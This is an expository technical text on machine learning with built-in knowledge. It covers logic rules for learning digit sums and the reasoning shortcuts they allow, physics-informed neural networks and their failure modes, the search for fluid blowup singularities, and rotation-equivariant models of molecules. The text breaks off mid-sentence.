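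Some sums narrow down the digits more than others. Only 0 + 0 makes 0 and only 9 + 9 makes 18, so these two sums identify both digits, while ten ordered pairs make 9. Once the network can recognise a 0, the sum of any pair that contains one is also the label for the other image.

Yang and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on 30,000 sums in one pass, and the network then read 98.4 per cent of single test digits correctly. If its mistakes on the two images are independent, about 97 per cent of its sums should be right. They also trained it on sums of two-digit numbers, where each label covers four images. With 15,000 of these sums, it read 97.6 per cent of single digits correctly. Halving the number of labels for the same number of images thus lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, though a sum between 0 and 198 is also a more informative label than one between 0 and 18.

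These figures do not show whether the addition rule saves data, because every system Yang and colleagues compared had the rule. They did not include a plain network trained to predict the sum directly. Sums are also not an especially efficient kind of label. Training on 30,000 sums gave 98.4 per cent, but Xu and colleagues reported the same figure using 100 digit labels and many unlabelled images, though with a different network. Learning from sums makes most sense when the sums already exist, as in an old ledger with column totals.

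### Why exact reasoning becomes expensive

The semantic loss and DeepProbLog both depend on weighted model counting, which adds up the probabilities of all the combinations that satisfy a logical formula. Two images have 100 possible combinations of digits, four have 10,000 and six have a million. Marconato and colleagues note that weighted model counting is #P-complete in general, which means a fast method for it would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any logical formula.

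The usual way to reduce the work is to compile the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications that shares intermediate results. One pass up the circuit gives the total probability, and one pass down gives the gradient. Xu and colleagues say that this reduces the number of steps for the one-digit rule from about $n^2$ to about $n$. A circuit can also use the structure of addition. Someone adding two three-digit numbers on paper only has to remember the carry from one column to the next, and a program that does the same considers 200 cases per column (ten digits times ten digits, with or without a carry) instead of a million combinations. But someone has to find such a structure, and not every rule has one. In the worst case, the circuit grows exponentially.

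Yang and colleagues avoid the counting. They round each of the network's probabilities to 0 or 1 and check which parts of the rule the rounded answer breaks. Rounding normally stops training, because a tiny change in a probability almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero. The straight-through estimator avoids this problem by ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. Each part of the rule then contributes its own term to the gradient, and a graphics processor can compute all the terms in parallel. The next table compares digit accuracy and training time on the addition tasks. It includes NeurASP, which uses a logic solver to list all the solutions of the rule.

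| Method | One-digit numbers | Two-digit numbers | Three-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 98.4%, 2,565 s | 97.6%, 22,699 s | unfinished after 24 hours |
| NeurASP | 97.9%, 292 s | 97.9%, 1,682 s | unfinished after 24 hours |
| Straight-through estimator | 97.5%, 22 s | 98.1%, 92 s | 97.8%, 402 s |

The approximation loses little accuracy here and is over a hundred times faster than DeepProbLog. Part of the speed difference is due to implementation, since DeepProbLog builds a new circuit for every training example and could not process examples in batches.

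The estimator computes its gradient from each clause separately, so it may miss how the clauses work together, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. On a task where the label indicates only whether a given digit appears among five images, one version of their method averaged 51 per cent digit accuracy, with a standard deviation of 25 points between runs. Turning the network's outputs into probabilities before rounding them raised the average to 95 per cent and made the results stable. DeepProbLog ran out of time on the same task.

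Other shortcuts in the computation have drawbacks too. Fuzzy logic needs no counting, but according to Marconato and colleagues it may give its best score to an answer that is partly true and partly false and satisfies no version of the original rule. Abductive learning looks for a single set of digits that adds up to the labelled sum and is close to the network's current guess, then trains on those digits as if they were labels. This takes little computation, but an early wrong guess can reinforce itself.

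### Sudoku without the solutions

Yang and colleagues also trained a network to solve Sudoku, using 56,000 puzzles and the rules of the game but no solutions. It solved 93.7 per cent of the test puzzles when it filled in one cell at a time, starting with its most confident prediction. The same network trained on the solutions, without the rules, solved 23.3 per cent. The rules of Sudoku are unusually complete, though, because they allow only one solution to a proper puzzle. An ordinary computer program given the rules solves every puzzle without training.

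With a stronger network designed for relational reasoning, Yang and colleagues found that the rules could replace about half of the labels. When they trained it on 30,000 solved puzzles and applied the rules to another 30,000 unsolved ones, it was about as accurate as the plain network trained on 60,000 solved puzzles. In a separate test with another network, they found that the simplest deductions helped less when there was more data, apparently because the network could learn them from the solved puzzles.

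The Sudoku experiments also include a test under distribution shift. The training puzzles had at least 26 digits filled in, while a second test set had between 17 and 34, making its puzzles much harder. On this set, the accuracy of the network trained with the rules fell from 93.7 to 27.4 per cent. The accuracy of SATNet, which learns logical structure from solved puzzles, fell from 67.8 to 6.8 per cent. The network with the rules kept a larger share of its accuracy (29 per cent against 10) but lost slightly more percentage points. Marra and colleagues expect knowledge to help under shift as long as it stays valid, and the rules of Sudoku hold for hard and easy puzzles alike. But the rules were used only during training, so the network had to tackle the hard puzzles with weights fitted to easier ones.

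### Right sums from wrong digits

A system trained on sums can also get every sum right while misreading the digits. Marconato and colleagues give an example with two training pairs, a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The network is supposed to read the four digits as what they are. But it could also read every 4 as a 3, every 5 as a 6, every 3 as a 1 and every 2 as a 4:

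| Images | True sum | Intended reading | Alternative reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 (training) | 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| 3 and 2 (training) | 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 5 and 3 (new) | 8 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| 2 and 4 (new) | 6 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 4 + 3 = 7 |

The alternative is a reasoning shortcut. On the training pairs its label accuracy is 100 per cent and its concept accuracy, the share of digits it reads correctly, is zero. It fails on new pairs even though it adds correctly. DeepProbLog's guarantee does not prevent this, because it only rules out sums that the network's digits cannot produce. Similarly, a driving system that mistakes pedestrians for red lights still stops for both. A shortcut may work well enough if nobody needs the digits and the pairs never change. It causes problems when someone reuses the digit reader for another task, or looks at its digits to find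 out why it gave a certain answer.

For these two training pairs, ten assignments of digits make 9 and six make 5, so there are 60 ways to read the four digits and 59 of them are shortcuts. In general, let $g$ stand for a combination of true concepts (here, a pair of digits), let $\beta$ be the rule that turns concepts into a label, and let $\alpha$ be a possible misreading that replaces each combination with another. The number of shortcuts is

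$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbf{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big] - 1,$$

where the sum covers every $\alpha$ that the network is able to learn, and the $-1$ removes the correct reading. More varied training data reduce the count, since $\alpha$ has to pass more tests. A rule that gives different labels to different concepts also reduces it, and so does a network that can learn fewer misreadings.

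The number of readings that fit the sums depends heavily on the network's design. Suppose that the training data contain all 100 pairs of digits, and that one network looks at both images together. It can then replace any pair with any other that has the same sum, for instance by swapping the two digits. Multiplying the possibilities for each pair gives about 5 × 10<sup>78</sup> readings that get every sum right. If the network has to read each image separately, and in the same way whether it comes first or second, only the correct reading is left. This is because a pair of identical digits $c$ has the sum $2c$, and the network gives both the same reading, so that reading must be $c$. Much of what makes the addition task solvable is thus the assumption that a digit means the same thing wherever it appears, though people tend to credit the arithmetic.

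Changing the rule can bring the shortcuts back. For example, the images might show only 0s and 1s, and the label might indicate whether the two digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 would then get every label right, even if it reads each image separately and has unlimited training data.

A theorem by Marconato and colleagues gives conditions under which this cannot happen. They assume that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. They also assume that the system cannot raise its confidence in a label by splitting probability between two sets of concepts that lead to different labels. This last assumption holds for DeepProbLog and the semantic loss. Under these assumptions, if the count of shortcuts is zero, every system that fits the labels as well as possible has also learned the right concepts.

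That theorem supposes unlimited data and perfect training. For finite data there is a guarantee by Wang and colleagues from 2023. It requires a network that reads each of $k$ images separately and in the same way, that is capable of reading them all correctly, and that is not infinitely flexible. The rule must give a different label to each set of $k$ identical concepts, as addition does. The error on single digits is then at most of the order of

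$$(\text{error on sums})^{1/k}.$$

The root appears because a misread digit is only certain to make the sum wrong when all the images in the example are misread in the same way. If a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of images are misread this way, all $k$ images are misread together in about $\varepsilon^k$ of examples, so the number of examples the guarantee requires grows roughly like $1/\varepsilon^k$. Halving the digit error would take 4 times as many sums with two images each, and 64 times as many with six. This is a worst case, and the straight-through estimator's 97.8 per cent on three-digit numbers, with six images per sum, suggests that far fewer examples are needed in practice.

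### What it takes to get the digits right

One remedy is to give the network more information. The example has only two training pairs, so we can compare the options by counting. In every row of this table, the network reads each image separately.

| Added information | Extra labels | Readings that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60 |
| Different digits must get different readings | 0 | 36 |
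| Whether the first digit of each pair is larger | 2 | 15 |
| One digit label, for a 4 | 1 | 6 |
| The product of each pair | 2 | 4 |
| Two digit labels, for a 4 and a 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Two more sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Products and comparisons together | 4 | 1 |

Learning the products as well as the sums is an example of learning several tasks at once. For these two pairs, the sum and the product together still allow unintended readings. For example, reading every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 also gives 9 and 20, because neither operation depends on the order of the numbers. Marconato and colleagues write that only the intended reading remains, which is not quite right here. Comparisons do depend on order, so adding them removes the last three shortcuts.

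For larger problems, nobody can do the count by hand. Marconato and colleagues describe a tool called countrss that turns the question into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has, before anyone trains a network. This is model counting again, so the tool also has to approximate. Another check, which needs no concept labels, is to train several networks on the same task and compare the digits they predict. If they all get the sums right but disagree about the digits, at least some of them have learned shortcuts. Agreement is weaker evidence that they read the digits correctly, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

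Labelling concepts directly is the most dependable remedy, but it can be expensive. If a network processes all the objects in an image together, ruling out every shortcut may require labels for every combination of concepts. A network that processes each object separately can apply what it learns from one combination to the others, and then needs far fewer labels.

Prototypes require even fewer labels. The developer labels a handful of examples of each concept, and the network classifies a new image by its distance from the average of each handful. In theory, one labelled example per concept (ten labels for digits) reduces the number of shortcuts as much as labelling everything, but only if the images of each concept form a separate cluster in the network's internal representation. Marconato and colleagues list direct labels and prototypes as each preventing all shortcuts on digit addition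 and on two collections of artificial scenes, but not on real driving images. Their list records only complete success or failure, so either method may still have helped on the driving images.

Methods that need no labels remove only some of the shortcuts. A common method trains a second network to redraw the image from the predicted concepts, which is hard if a 2 and a 5 have received the same reading. This corresponds to the second row of the table, where 35 wrong readings remain because they only shuffle the digits. Someone could repair a shuffle afterwards by finding out which reading stands for which digit, but renaming cannot separate two digits that the network gives the same reading.

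A developer who cannot remove the shortcuts can still try to find out which concepts they affect. A method called bears trains an ensemble of five to ten networks, with a term in the loss that encourages them to find different solutions. In the four-digit example, one network might read a 4 correctly and another might read it as a 3. Their averaged prediction is then split between the two, which warns the user not to trust that concept. The method needs several times as much computation as a single network but no concept labels. The disagreement also shows where a label would be most useful. In tests that Marconato and colleagues cite, choosing labels this way worked better than using a single network's uncertainty.

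A single standard network cannot give such a warning reliably, because it treats the concepts as independent. In the task with 0 and 1, when the two digits differ, the network should give probability one half to "0 and 1" and one half to "1 and 0". But if it gives each image an even chance of being 0 or 1, it also assigns a quarter to "0 and 0" and a quarter to "1 and 1", both of which contradict the label. Training penalises this, which pushes the network towards unjustified confidence in one of the two readings. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step and can therefore represent the dependence between them. It matches or improves on bears in concept accuracy on out-of-distribution data, and needs only one model.

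A large pretrained model could also provide the concept labels instead of a person, which would remove most of the labelling work. This seems an obvious thing to try for concepts as common as digits or traffic lights, but Marconato and colleagues caution that such models still get even basic concepts wrong, and that their mistakes would add noise to the training.

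## Solving the equations of physics with little or no data

The addition rule still needed labelled sums, but a law of physics can provide enough information that a network needs no labels inside the region it has to predict. The law and the conditions at the region's edges leave only one answer, and the network is trained to find it. Researchers call networks trained this way physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs.

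### A network in place of the unknown function

Take a thin metal rod whose ends stay at 0°C. Its temperature $u(t,x)$ depends on the time $t$ and the position $x$, and it follows the heat equation,

$$u_t = \kappa\, u_{xx}.$$

The subscripts stand for derivatives. $u_t$ is the rate at which the temperature changes at one point, $u_{xx}$ measures how the temperature curve bends there, and $\kappa$ depends on how well the metal conducts heat. At a hot spot the curve bends downwards, so the temperature falls. A conventional solver divides the rod into short pieces and time into short steps, then calculates the temperatures step by step.

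*Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)* (Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis, 2017) instead represents the unknown function with a neural network that takes $t$ and $x$ as inputs and outputs a temperature $\hat u(t,x)$. Since the network is a formula, its derivatives are formulas too. For example, if a neuron computes $\tanh(2x-3t)$, its derivative with respect to time is $-3\,(1-\tanh^2(2x-3t))$. Automatic differentiation applies such rules layer by layer to compute the derivatives of the whole network, exact up to rounding. Ordinary training already uses it to compute the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

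The program then picks many points inside the region, the collocation points, and computes the residual at each of them. The residual is the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation:

$$r(t,x) = \hat u_t - \kappa\,\hat u_{xx}.$$

The loss adds its square to the usual misfit:

$$L = \frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i=1}^{N_u}\big(\hat u(t_i,x_i)-u_i\big)^2 + \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{j=1}^{N_f} r(t_j,x_j)^2 .$$

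The first sum covers the known temperatures, which are those at the start, those at the two ends and any measurements in between. The second sum is a soft constraint, like the density penalty for the lakes, and needs no measured temperatures.

Suppose that $\kappa = 1$, that the rod runs from $x=0$ to $x=\pi$, and that it starts with the temperature $\sin x$. Halfway through training, the network might compute $\hat u = (1-t)\sin x$. This matches the start and both ends, so the first sum is zero. The derivatives are $\hat u_t = -\sin x$ and $\hat u_{xx} = -(1-t)\sin x$, which makes the residual

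$$r = -\sin x + (1-t)\sin x = -t\sin x .$$

In the middle of the rod at $t = 0.5$, the network's temperature is falling at a rate of 1, but according to the equation it should fall at 0.5. The residual is −0.5, and the point adds the square of this, 0.25, to the second sum. The exact solution, $e^{-t}\sin x$, has a residual of zero everywhere and gives a temperature of 0.61 at that point, compared with the network's 0.5.

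### What the first experiments showed

The main example in the 2017 paper is Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional model of a moving fluid:

$$u_t + u\,u_x = \nu\,u_{xx}.$$

Fast fluid catches up with slower fluid ahead, so a smooth wave steepens until it is almost a jump, which the viscosity $\nu$ keeps from becoming perfectly sharp. Raissi and colleagues gave a network with 3,021 weights 100 known values from the starting time and the edges of the domain, plus 10,000 collocation points. After about a minute of training on one graphics card, its relative error was 0.07 per cent.

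Adding collocation points did not reliably reduce the error. With the same 100 known values, the error was 6.6 per cent for 2,000 collocation points, 27 per cent for 4,000, 0.07 per cent for 7,000 and 0.22 per cent for 8,000.

Raissi and colleagues call the method data-efficient, but the 100 values are part of the problem statement, and a conventional solver can work from the same information. Showing a saving in data would require a comparison with the same network trained without the residual term. Their table of errors doesn't include that case, since it starts at 2,000 collocation points.

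The argument is stronger when part of the equation is unknown. In *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)* (2017), the same team wrote Burgers' equation as $u_t + c\,u\,u_x = \nu\,u_{xx}$ and treated $c$ and $\nu$ as two more weights. Training adjusted them together with the rest of the network until the equation fitted a set of scattered readings:

| Readings | Noise | Error in $c$ | Error in $\nu$ |
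|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | none | 0.13% | 13.9% |
| 500 | 1% | 0.52% | 0.48% |
| 500 | 10% | 1.32% | 4.06% |
| 2,000 | none | 0.10% | 0.47% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 2,000 | 10% | 0.10% | 6.39% |

With 500 readings, the viscosity estimate was far more accurate with a little noise than with none. Noise shouldn't improve the estimate, so the difference is probably luck in training, and single entries in the table are not very reliable. The viscosity may be harder to estimate because it hardly affects the flow except near the jump.

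A second test used the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description of viscous fluids, for a flow past a cylinder. The network recovered the two coefficients, with errors of 0.08 and 4.7 per cent, from 5,000 velocity readings, 1 per cent of a simulated data set. It also reproduced the pressure pattern without any pressure readings. A conventional solver can't start without the coefficients, so someone would have to run it repeatedly with different guesses to find them.

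The cylinder network also had a hard constraint. The network's output was a function $\psi$, from which the program computed the two velocities as $\psi_y$ and $-\psi_x$. The rate at which fluid appears or disappears is then $\psi_{yx}-\psi_{xy}$, which is zero for any setting of the weights.

Another version of the method needs only two snapshots of the flow. Without noise, about 200 readings at $t=0.1$ and 200 at $t=0.9$ gave the viscosity to within 2 per cent. When the snapshots were only 0.2 apart and the noise was 10 per cent, the error rose to 84 per cent, presumably because the flow had changed too little between them. All these readings came from exact or simulated solutions, so the assumed form of the equation was exactly right, as it rarely is for real measurements.

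### Small residuals and large errors

A trained network's residual is small but not zero, and the error that it leaves room for depends on the equation. Consider $u' = 10\,(u-1)$ with $u(0)=1$, whose solution stays at 1 forever. The function

$$\hat u = 1 + 0.001\,(e^{10t}-1)$$

also starts at 1, and its residual is 0.01 at every moment, so its loss is a mere 0.0001. By $t=1$ it has reached 23. This equation magnifies any small departure about 22,000 times per unit of time. Heat conduction smooths departures out, so a small residual is more reassuring there.

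Even with heat, small residuals can add up. Suppose that a rod of length 1 has a temperature of 1 everywhere and perfect insulation, so that no heat enters or leaves. The function $\hat u = 1+0.01t$ has the right start and no heat flow at the ends, and its residual is again 0.01. But after 100 units of time the rod contains twice as much heat as it started with. In general, the total heat in an insulated rod drifts at the rate

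$$\frac{d}{dt}\int \hat u\,dx = \int r\,dx .$$

Many conventional solvers avoid this by calculating the heat that flows between neighbouring pieces of the rod, then adding to one piece exactly what they subtract from the other. A PINN guarantees conservation only if it is built into the network's architecture.

The residual can also mislead someone choosing between two solutions. In *Discovery of Singularities in Partial Differential Equations Using Adaptive Numerical Discretizations*, Yang, Amoudruz and Koumoutsakos (2026) computed the same solution of Burgers' equation with a PINN and with a polynomial method. The PINN had the smaller maximum residual ($9\times10^{-15}$ against $56\times10^{-15}$) but the larger error ($4.5\times10^{-15}$ against $1.2\times10^{-15}$). Both errors are close to the limit of computer arithmetic, so choosing the PINN's solution for its smaller residual would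 do no harm in this case.

### When the coefficients grow

Sometimes the training itself fails. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tried the advection equation,

$$u_t + \beta\,u_x = 0,$$

which moves a wave along at speed $\beta$ without changing its shape. A wave that starts as $\sin x$ becomes $\sin(x-\beta t)$. PINNs coped well at low speeds, but once $\beta$ exceeded about 10 their error approached 100 per cent, which is no better than predicting zero everywhere. Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that the networks were flexible enough to represent the right answer. The residual term had made the loss very hard to minimise.

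A short calculation suggests why. If the network's wave travels 1 per cent too fast, its residual has an amplitude of $0.01\beta$, which adds $0.00005\beta^2$ to the loss. The same relative error therefore adds 0.00005 for $\beta=1$ and 0.045 for $\beta=30$, which is 900 times as much. A flat line at zero has no residual at any speed, so its only loss comes from missing the starting wave. The network can avoid nearly all of that loss too, by matching the starting wave and then dropping to zero before the earliest collocation point. *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting* (2026) attributes the failures to overfitting, and a network that does this would be a clear example, since it satisfies the equation at the training points but not between them.

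Krishnapriyan and colleagues also proposed two remedies. The first starts training with a small $\beta$ and raises it gradually. The second solves one slice of time after another instead of the whole period at once. These remedies reduced the error by a factor of ten to a hundred, so the failures are not inherent in the networks. However, the second remedy brings back the time steps of a conventional solver.

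More recent work has concentrated on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026), in *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on $\mathbb{R}^3$*, compare three of them on a hard fluid problem:

| Optimiser | Typical mean squared residual | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adam (the usual choice) | $10^{-4}$ | standard |
| SS-eSOAP | $10^{-6}$ | 15% more per step |
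| SS-Broyden | $10^{-10}$ | much higher, so only for the final stage |

The two newer methods estimate the curvature of the loss as well as its slope, which helps when the loss is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Ganeshram and colleagues also use 64-bit numbers, move collocation points to where the residual is largest, and rebalance the terms of the loss during training.

*Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), a paper from a collaboration with Google DeepMind, uses a more computationally demanding optimiser, the full Gauss–Newton method. At each step, this method approximates every residual as a linear function of the weights and solves the resulting least-squares problem. With 10,000 weights, this involves a matrix of 100 million entries, so the method is practical only for small networks. The paper's networks had at most tens of thousands of weights. For several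 solutions, a second network then learned the error left by the first, and the final answer was the sum of their outputs.

### Comparisons with conventional solvers

Anyone who knows the whole equation can use an ordinary solver, so a PINN is worth using only if it is faster or more accurate. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed articles that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluids. Of the 76 that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, 60 (79 per cent) used a weak baseline. A baseline is weak if, for example, the solver is slower than another available one, or runs on a much finer grid than it needs to match the network's accuracy.

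McGreivy and Hakim also found widespread signs of outcome reporting bias, where researchers leave out their less favourable results, and of publication bias, where studies with negative results stay unpublished. The results in the 16 articles with adequate baselines may therefore be too favourable as well. The review covers machine learning for these equations in general, so the 79 per cent figure is not specific to PINNs, and it is not evidence against using them to find unknown coefficients.

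Yang and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They kept the central idea of a PINN, minimising the squared residual, but replaced the network with polynomials on overlapping patches. The unknowns are then the values of the solution at grid points, and the solution's derivatives depend linearly on these values. For three solutions of Burgers' equation, the polynomials took 0.4 to 0.8 seconds, while the PINN took 159 to 872 seconds and had slightly larger errors. On a harder one-dimensional model, the polynomials took 13 seconds, while an earlier search with networks had reportedly taken three hours.

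The comparison isn't entirely fair to the networks, because Yang and colleagues built the PINN for Burgers' equation themselves and, for the harder model, started from a number that earlier work had found. Still, it is hard to attribute a gap of several hundred times to these choices alone. The gap suggests that much of what people credit to the neural network comes from minimising the residual.

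Networks could have an advantage in problems with many dimensions, where grids become too large to use. A grid with 100 points along each of six axes has a trillion points. But Raissi and colleagues warned in 2017 that the number of collocation points could become a severe bottleneck in such problems too.

A trained PINN also solves only one problem. It must be retrained for a rod with a different starting temperature. The loss doesn't constrain its predictions for times after the last collocation point, so there is little reason to expect it to be robust outside the training region. Ganeshram and colleagues suggest neural operators, which learn to solve a family of related problems.

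### How much an equation helps with noisy measurements

PINNs have a better case when there are some measurements, they are noisy, and the equation is known but may not hold exactly. Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method*, worked out how much the equation helps in this situation. Given $n$ measurements $y_i$ at points $x_i$, they look for the function $f$ that minimises

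$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 + \alpha\,\|f\|^2 + \mu\,\|Df\|^2 .$$

The middle term favours smooth functions, and $Df$ is the residual of the equation $Df=0$. If the equation is linear, they prove that the minimiser is a kernel estimator, meaning a weighted sum of fixed functions centred on the measurements. Linear algebra gives the weights, which avoids the training failures of PINNs. A well-developed theory also describes how fast such estimators learn.

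Their example has one variable and the simplest possible equation, $f'=0$, which means that $f$ is constant. If this is true, only one number is unknown. The average of $n$ noisy measurements estimates it with a squared error proportional to $1/n$. Without the equation, the estimator has to find an entire curve, and the best rate that anyone can guarantee for curves of this smoothness is $n^{-2/3}$. Doumèche and colleagues prove a bound that connects the two cases. Without constants and logarithms, it is

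$$\|Df^\star\|\,n^{-2/3} + n^{-1},$$

where $f^\star$ is the true function, so that $\|Df^\star\|$ measures how wrong the equation is. Setting the constants to 1 gives an idea of the number of measurements needed for a squared error of 0.0001:

| How wrong the equation is, $\Vert Df^\star\Vert$ | Measurements needed |
|---|---|
| 0 (exactly right) | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | about 46,000 |
| 1 | about 1,000,000 |
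| No equation used | 1,000,000 |

An exact equation improves the rate of learning. A slightly wrong equation helps a lot at first, but with enough data the slower term in the error dominates and the improvement is only a constant factor. With a badly wrong equation, the rate is no worse than with no equation, provided that the weights $\alpha$ and $\mu$ suit the amount of data.

Most equations in physics leave more than one number undetermined. The advection equation, for example, reduces the unknown from a surface in time and space to a curve, the starting wave, so the saving should be smaller than in the previous example. The theory also requires a linear equation, which excludes the Burgers and Navier–Stokes equations.

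In *Physics-informed kernel learning* (2024), the same four researchers turned the theory into a practical method by building $f$ from sines and cosines. The method can calculate how much a particular equation speeds up learning, and they show that it can be more accurate than PINNs while taking less computing time. As with the polynomials, the knowledge helps even without a neural network.

### The search for unstable singularities

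The most impressive results with PINNs come from a problem in pure mathematics that involves no measurements. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, and the Navier–Stokes equations add viscosity. Mathematicians want to know whether an initially smooth flow can "blow up", or develop a singularity in which the velocity or its gradient becomes infinite after a finite time.

Burgers' equation without viscosity has a blowup simple enough to check by hand. The trick is to look for a flow that keeps its shape while it shrinks towards a point. If $s = 1-t$ is the time left before the blowup, such a flow has the form

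$$u = s^{\lambda}\,U\!\left(\frac{x}{s^{1+\lambda}}\right).$$

Call the fraction in the brackets $y$. Putting this form into the equation removes the time and leaves an equation for the profile $U$ alone:

$$-\lambda U + \big((1+\lambda)\,y + U\big)\,U' = 0 .$$

For $\lambda = 1/2$, the curve $y = -U-U^3$ solves it. The curve's slope at the centre is −1, so the slope of the actual flow there is $-1/(1-t)$, which is −10 at $t=0.9$, −100 at $t=0.99$ and infinite at $t=1$. Smooth profiles exist only for certain exponents, here 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on. For harder equations nobody has a formula for the profile, but a PINN can search for it by minimising the residual, and can treat the exponent as another unknown, like the viscosity in the 2017 experiments.

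A simulation that runs forward in time finds stable singularities, which still form if the starting state changes slightly. An unstable singularity forms only from an infinitely precise starting state, so even a rounding error is enough to prevent it. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the Navier–Stokes prize problem, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that many people expect the realistic equations to have unstable singularities. A PINN solves for the singularity's profile directly instead of running the flow forward, so this instability does not disrupt it.

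With this approach, *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* presented new families of unstable singularities for fluid seeping through a porous material and for the three-dimensional Euler equations with a wall. Some solutions were accurate to nearly the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The profiles get harder to compute as the instability increases, and an illustration by Google DeepMind (2025) shows their peaks becoming taller and sharper. *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025) improved the training for such peaks and confirmed a fourth unstable solution for the porous material.

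These are approximate solutions, and a proof must also show that an exact one lies nearby. Computer-assisted proofs do this by rigorously bounding the residual and how far the equation can magnify it. High precision helps because a smaller residual can be magnified more before the proof fails. According to Yang and colleagues, a stable profile for the Euler equations with a wall was first identified with a PINN and later established by a computer-assisted proof. This order doesn't show that the proof needed the network. An outside researcher quoted in Physics World's *Neural networks discover unstable singularities in fluid systems* pointed out that even a singularity in the Euler equations would leave the question about Navier–Stokes open.

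### The blowup proofs of 2026

In September 2026, Ganeshram and colleagues reported that a PINN had found a candidate for a blowup in the Euler equations with no walls and no outside force. In earlier simulations, Hou and colleagues had weakened convection, one term of the equations, and then strengthened it step by step, but they lost track of the singularity at 40 per cent of full strength. The PINN found profiles all the way up to full strength. Training failed whenever the team imposed a common symmetry assumption, and without suitable constraints the network could settle on trivial solutions, like the flat line for the advection equation.

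Ganeshram and colleagues converted the network's profile into piecewise polynomials and proved bounds on the residual, but their proof of stability is unfinished. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called the profile a promising candidate and warned that the missing step might still take enormous effort.

Several proofs of blowup that appeared around the same time took another route. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a blowup in the Navier–Stokes equations with an outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof and that the proof-checking language Lean verified it. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, also with much help from AI, proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. Tao explains that their method builds the flow by repeatedly adding small high-frequency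 corrections, each of which the existing flow then amplifies. It does not start from a profile found by a PINN. Ganeshram and colleagues describe these concurrent results as almost entirely the work of large language models.

The proof for Navier–Stokes without an outside force, which Alpöge and Buckmaster released in November, is closer to the PINN approach. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, outlines its strategy. The proof begins with a numerical approximation to a flow that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution exists nearby. A PINN could have produced that approximation, and Buckmaster also co-authored the 2025 search for unstable singularities. But Tao does not specify the numerical method, and a conventional solver could also have produced the approximation.

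## Symmetry built into models of molecules and proteins

Physicists know the equations that govern atoms, but solving them takes so much computing that chemists train networks to approximate the solutions. The designers of most of these networks build in the simpler fact that a molecule has the same energy whichever way it faces, and leave out quantum mechanics.

### The energy stays the same and the forces turn

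An interatomic potential is a function $V$ that takes the position and chemical element of every atom and returns the energy of the whole arrangement. The force on atom $i$ is the downhill slope of that energy,

$$\mathbf F_i = -\frac{\partial V}{\partial \mathbf r_i},$$

where $\mathbf r_i$ is the atom's position. Given the forces, a program can move the atoms in tiny time steps and so simulate a melting crystal or a drug in water. This is called molecular dynamics. The training labels usually come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical calculation whose cost grows with the cube of the number of electrons. Labels are therefore expensive, and any knowledge that saves some of them is valuable.

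Suppose that a rotation $R$ turns every position in a molecule $X$. If there is no outside field, no direction in space is special, so

$$V(RX) = V(X).$$

This property is invariance. The forces are arrows attached to the atoms, and they turn with the molecule:

$$\mathbf F(RX) = R\,\mathbf F(X).$$

A model is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the corresponding way. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form, $f(gX) = \rho(g)\,f(X)$, where $g$ is a rotation or reflection and $\rho(g)$ is its effect on the output. For an energy, $\rho(g)$ is 1. If a network predicts an invariant energy, the forces computed from the slope of that energy with respect to the atomic positions are automatically equivariant.

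In a simple model, two atoms joined by a spring have energy $V = 5(d-1)^2$, where $d$ is the distance between them. With the first atom at (0, 0) and the second at (1.2, 0), the energy is 0.2 and the force on the second atom is (−2, 0), back towards the first. A quarter turn moves the second atom to (0, 1.2). The energy is still 0.2, but the force rotates with the atoms and becomes (0, −2).

If every training molecule lay along the horizontal axis, a network that receives coordinates could learn $5(x-1)^2$, where $x$ is the horizontal gap, and fit all the training labels exactly. But for the turned molecule $x$ is 0, so the network predicts an energy of 5 and a force of 10 that pushes the second atom sideways. A network whose only input is $d$ cannot make this mistake. *Efficient, Equivariant Predictions of Distributed Charge Models* (2026) includes a similar test with three points, in which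 a plain network trained on points in one plane failed on rotated ones and an equivariant network did not.

### Three ways to supply the symmetry

The most direct way is to build the symmetry into the network's layers. Many earlier designs passed only distances and angles between atoms, which guarantees invariance but throws away directions early on. An equivariant layer keeps them. In its simplest form, it gives each atom an arrow

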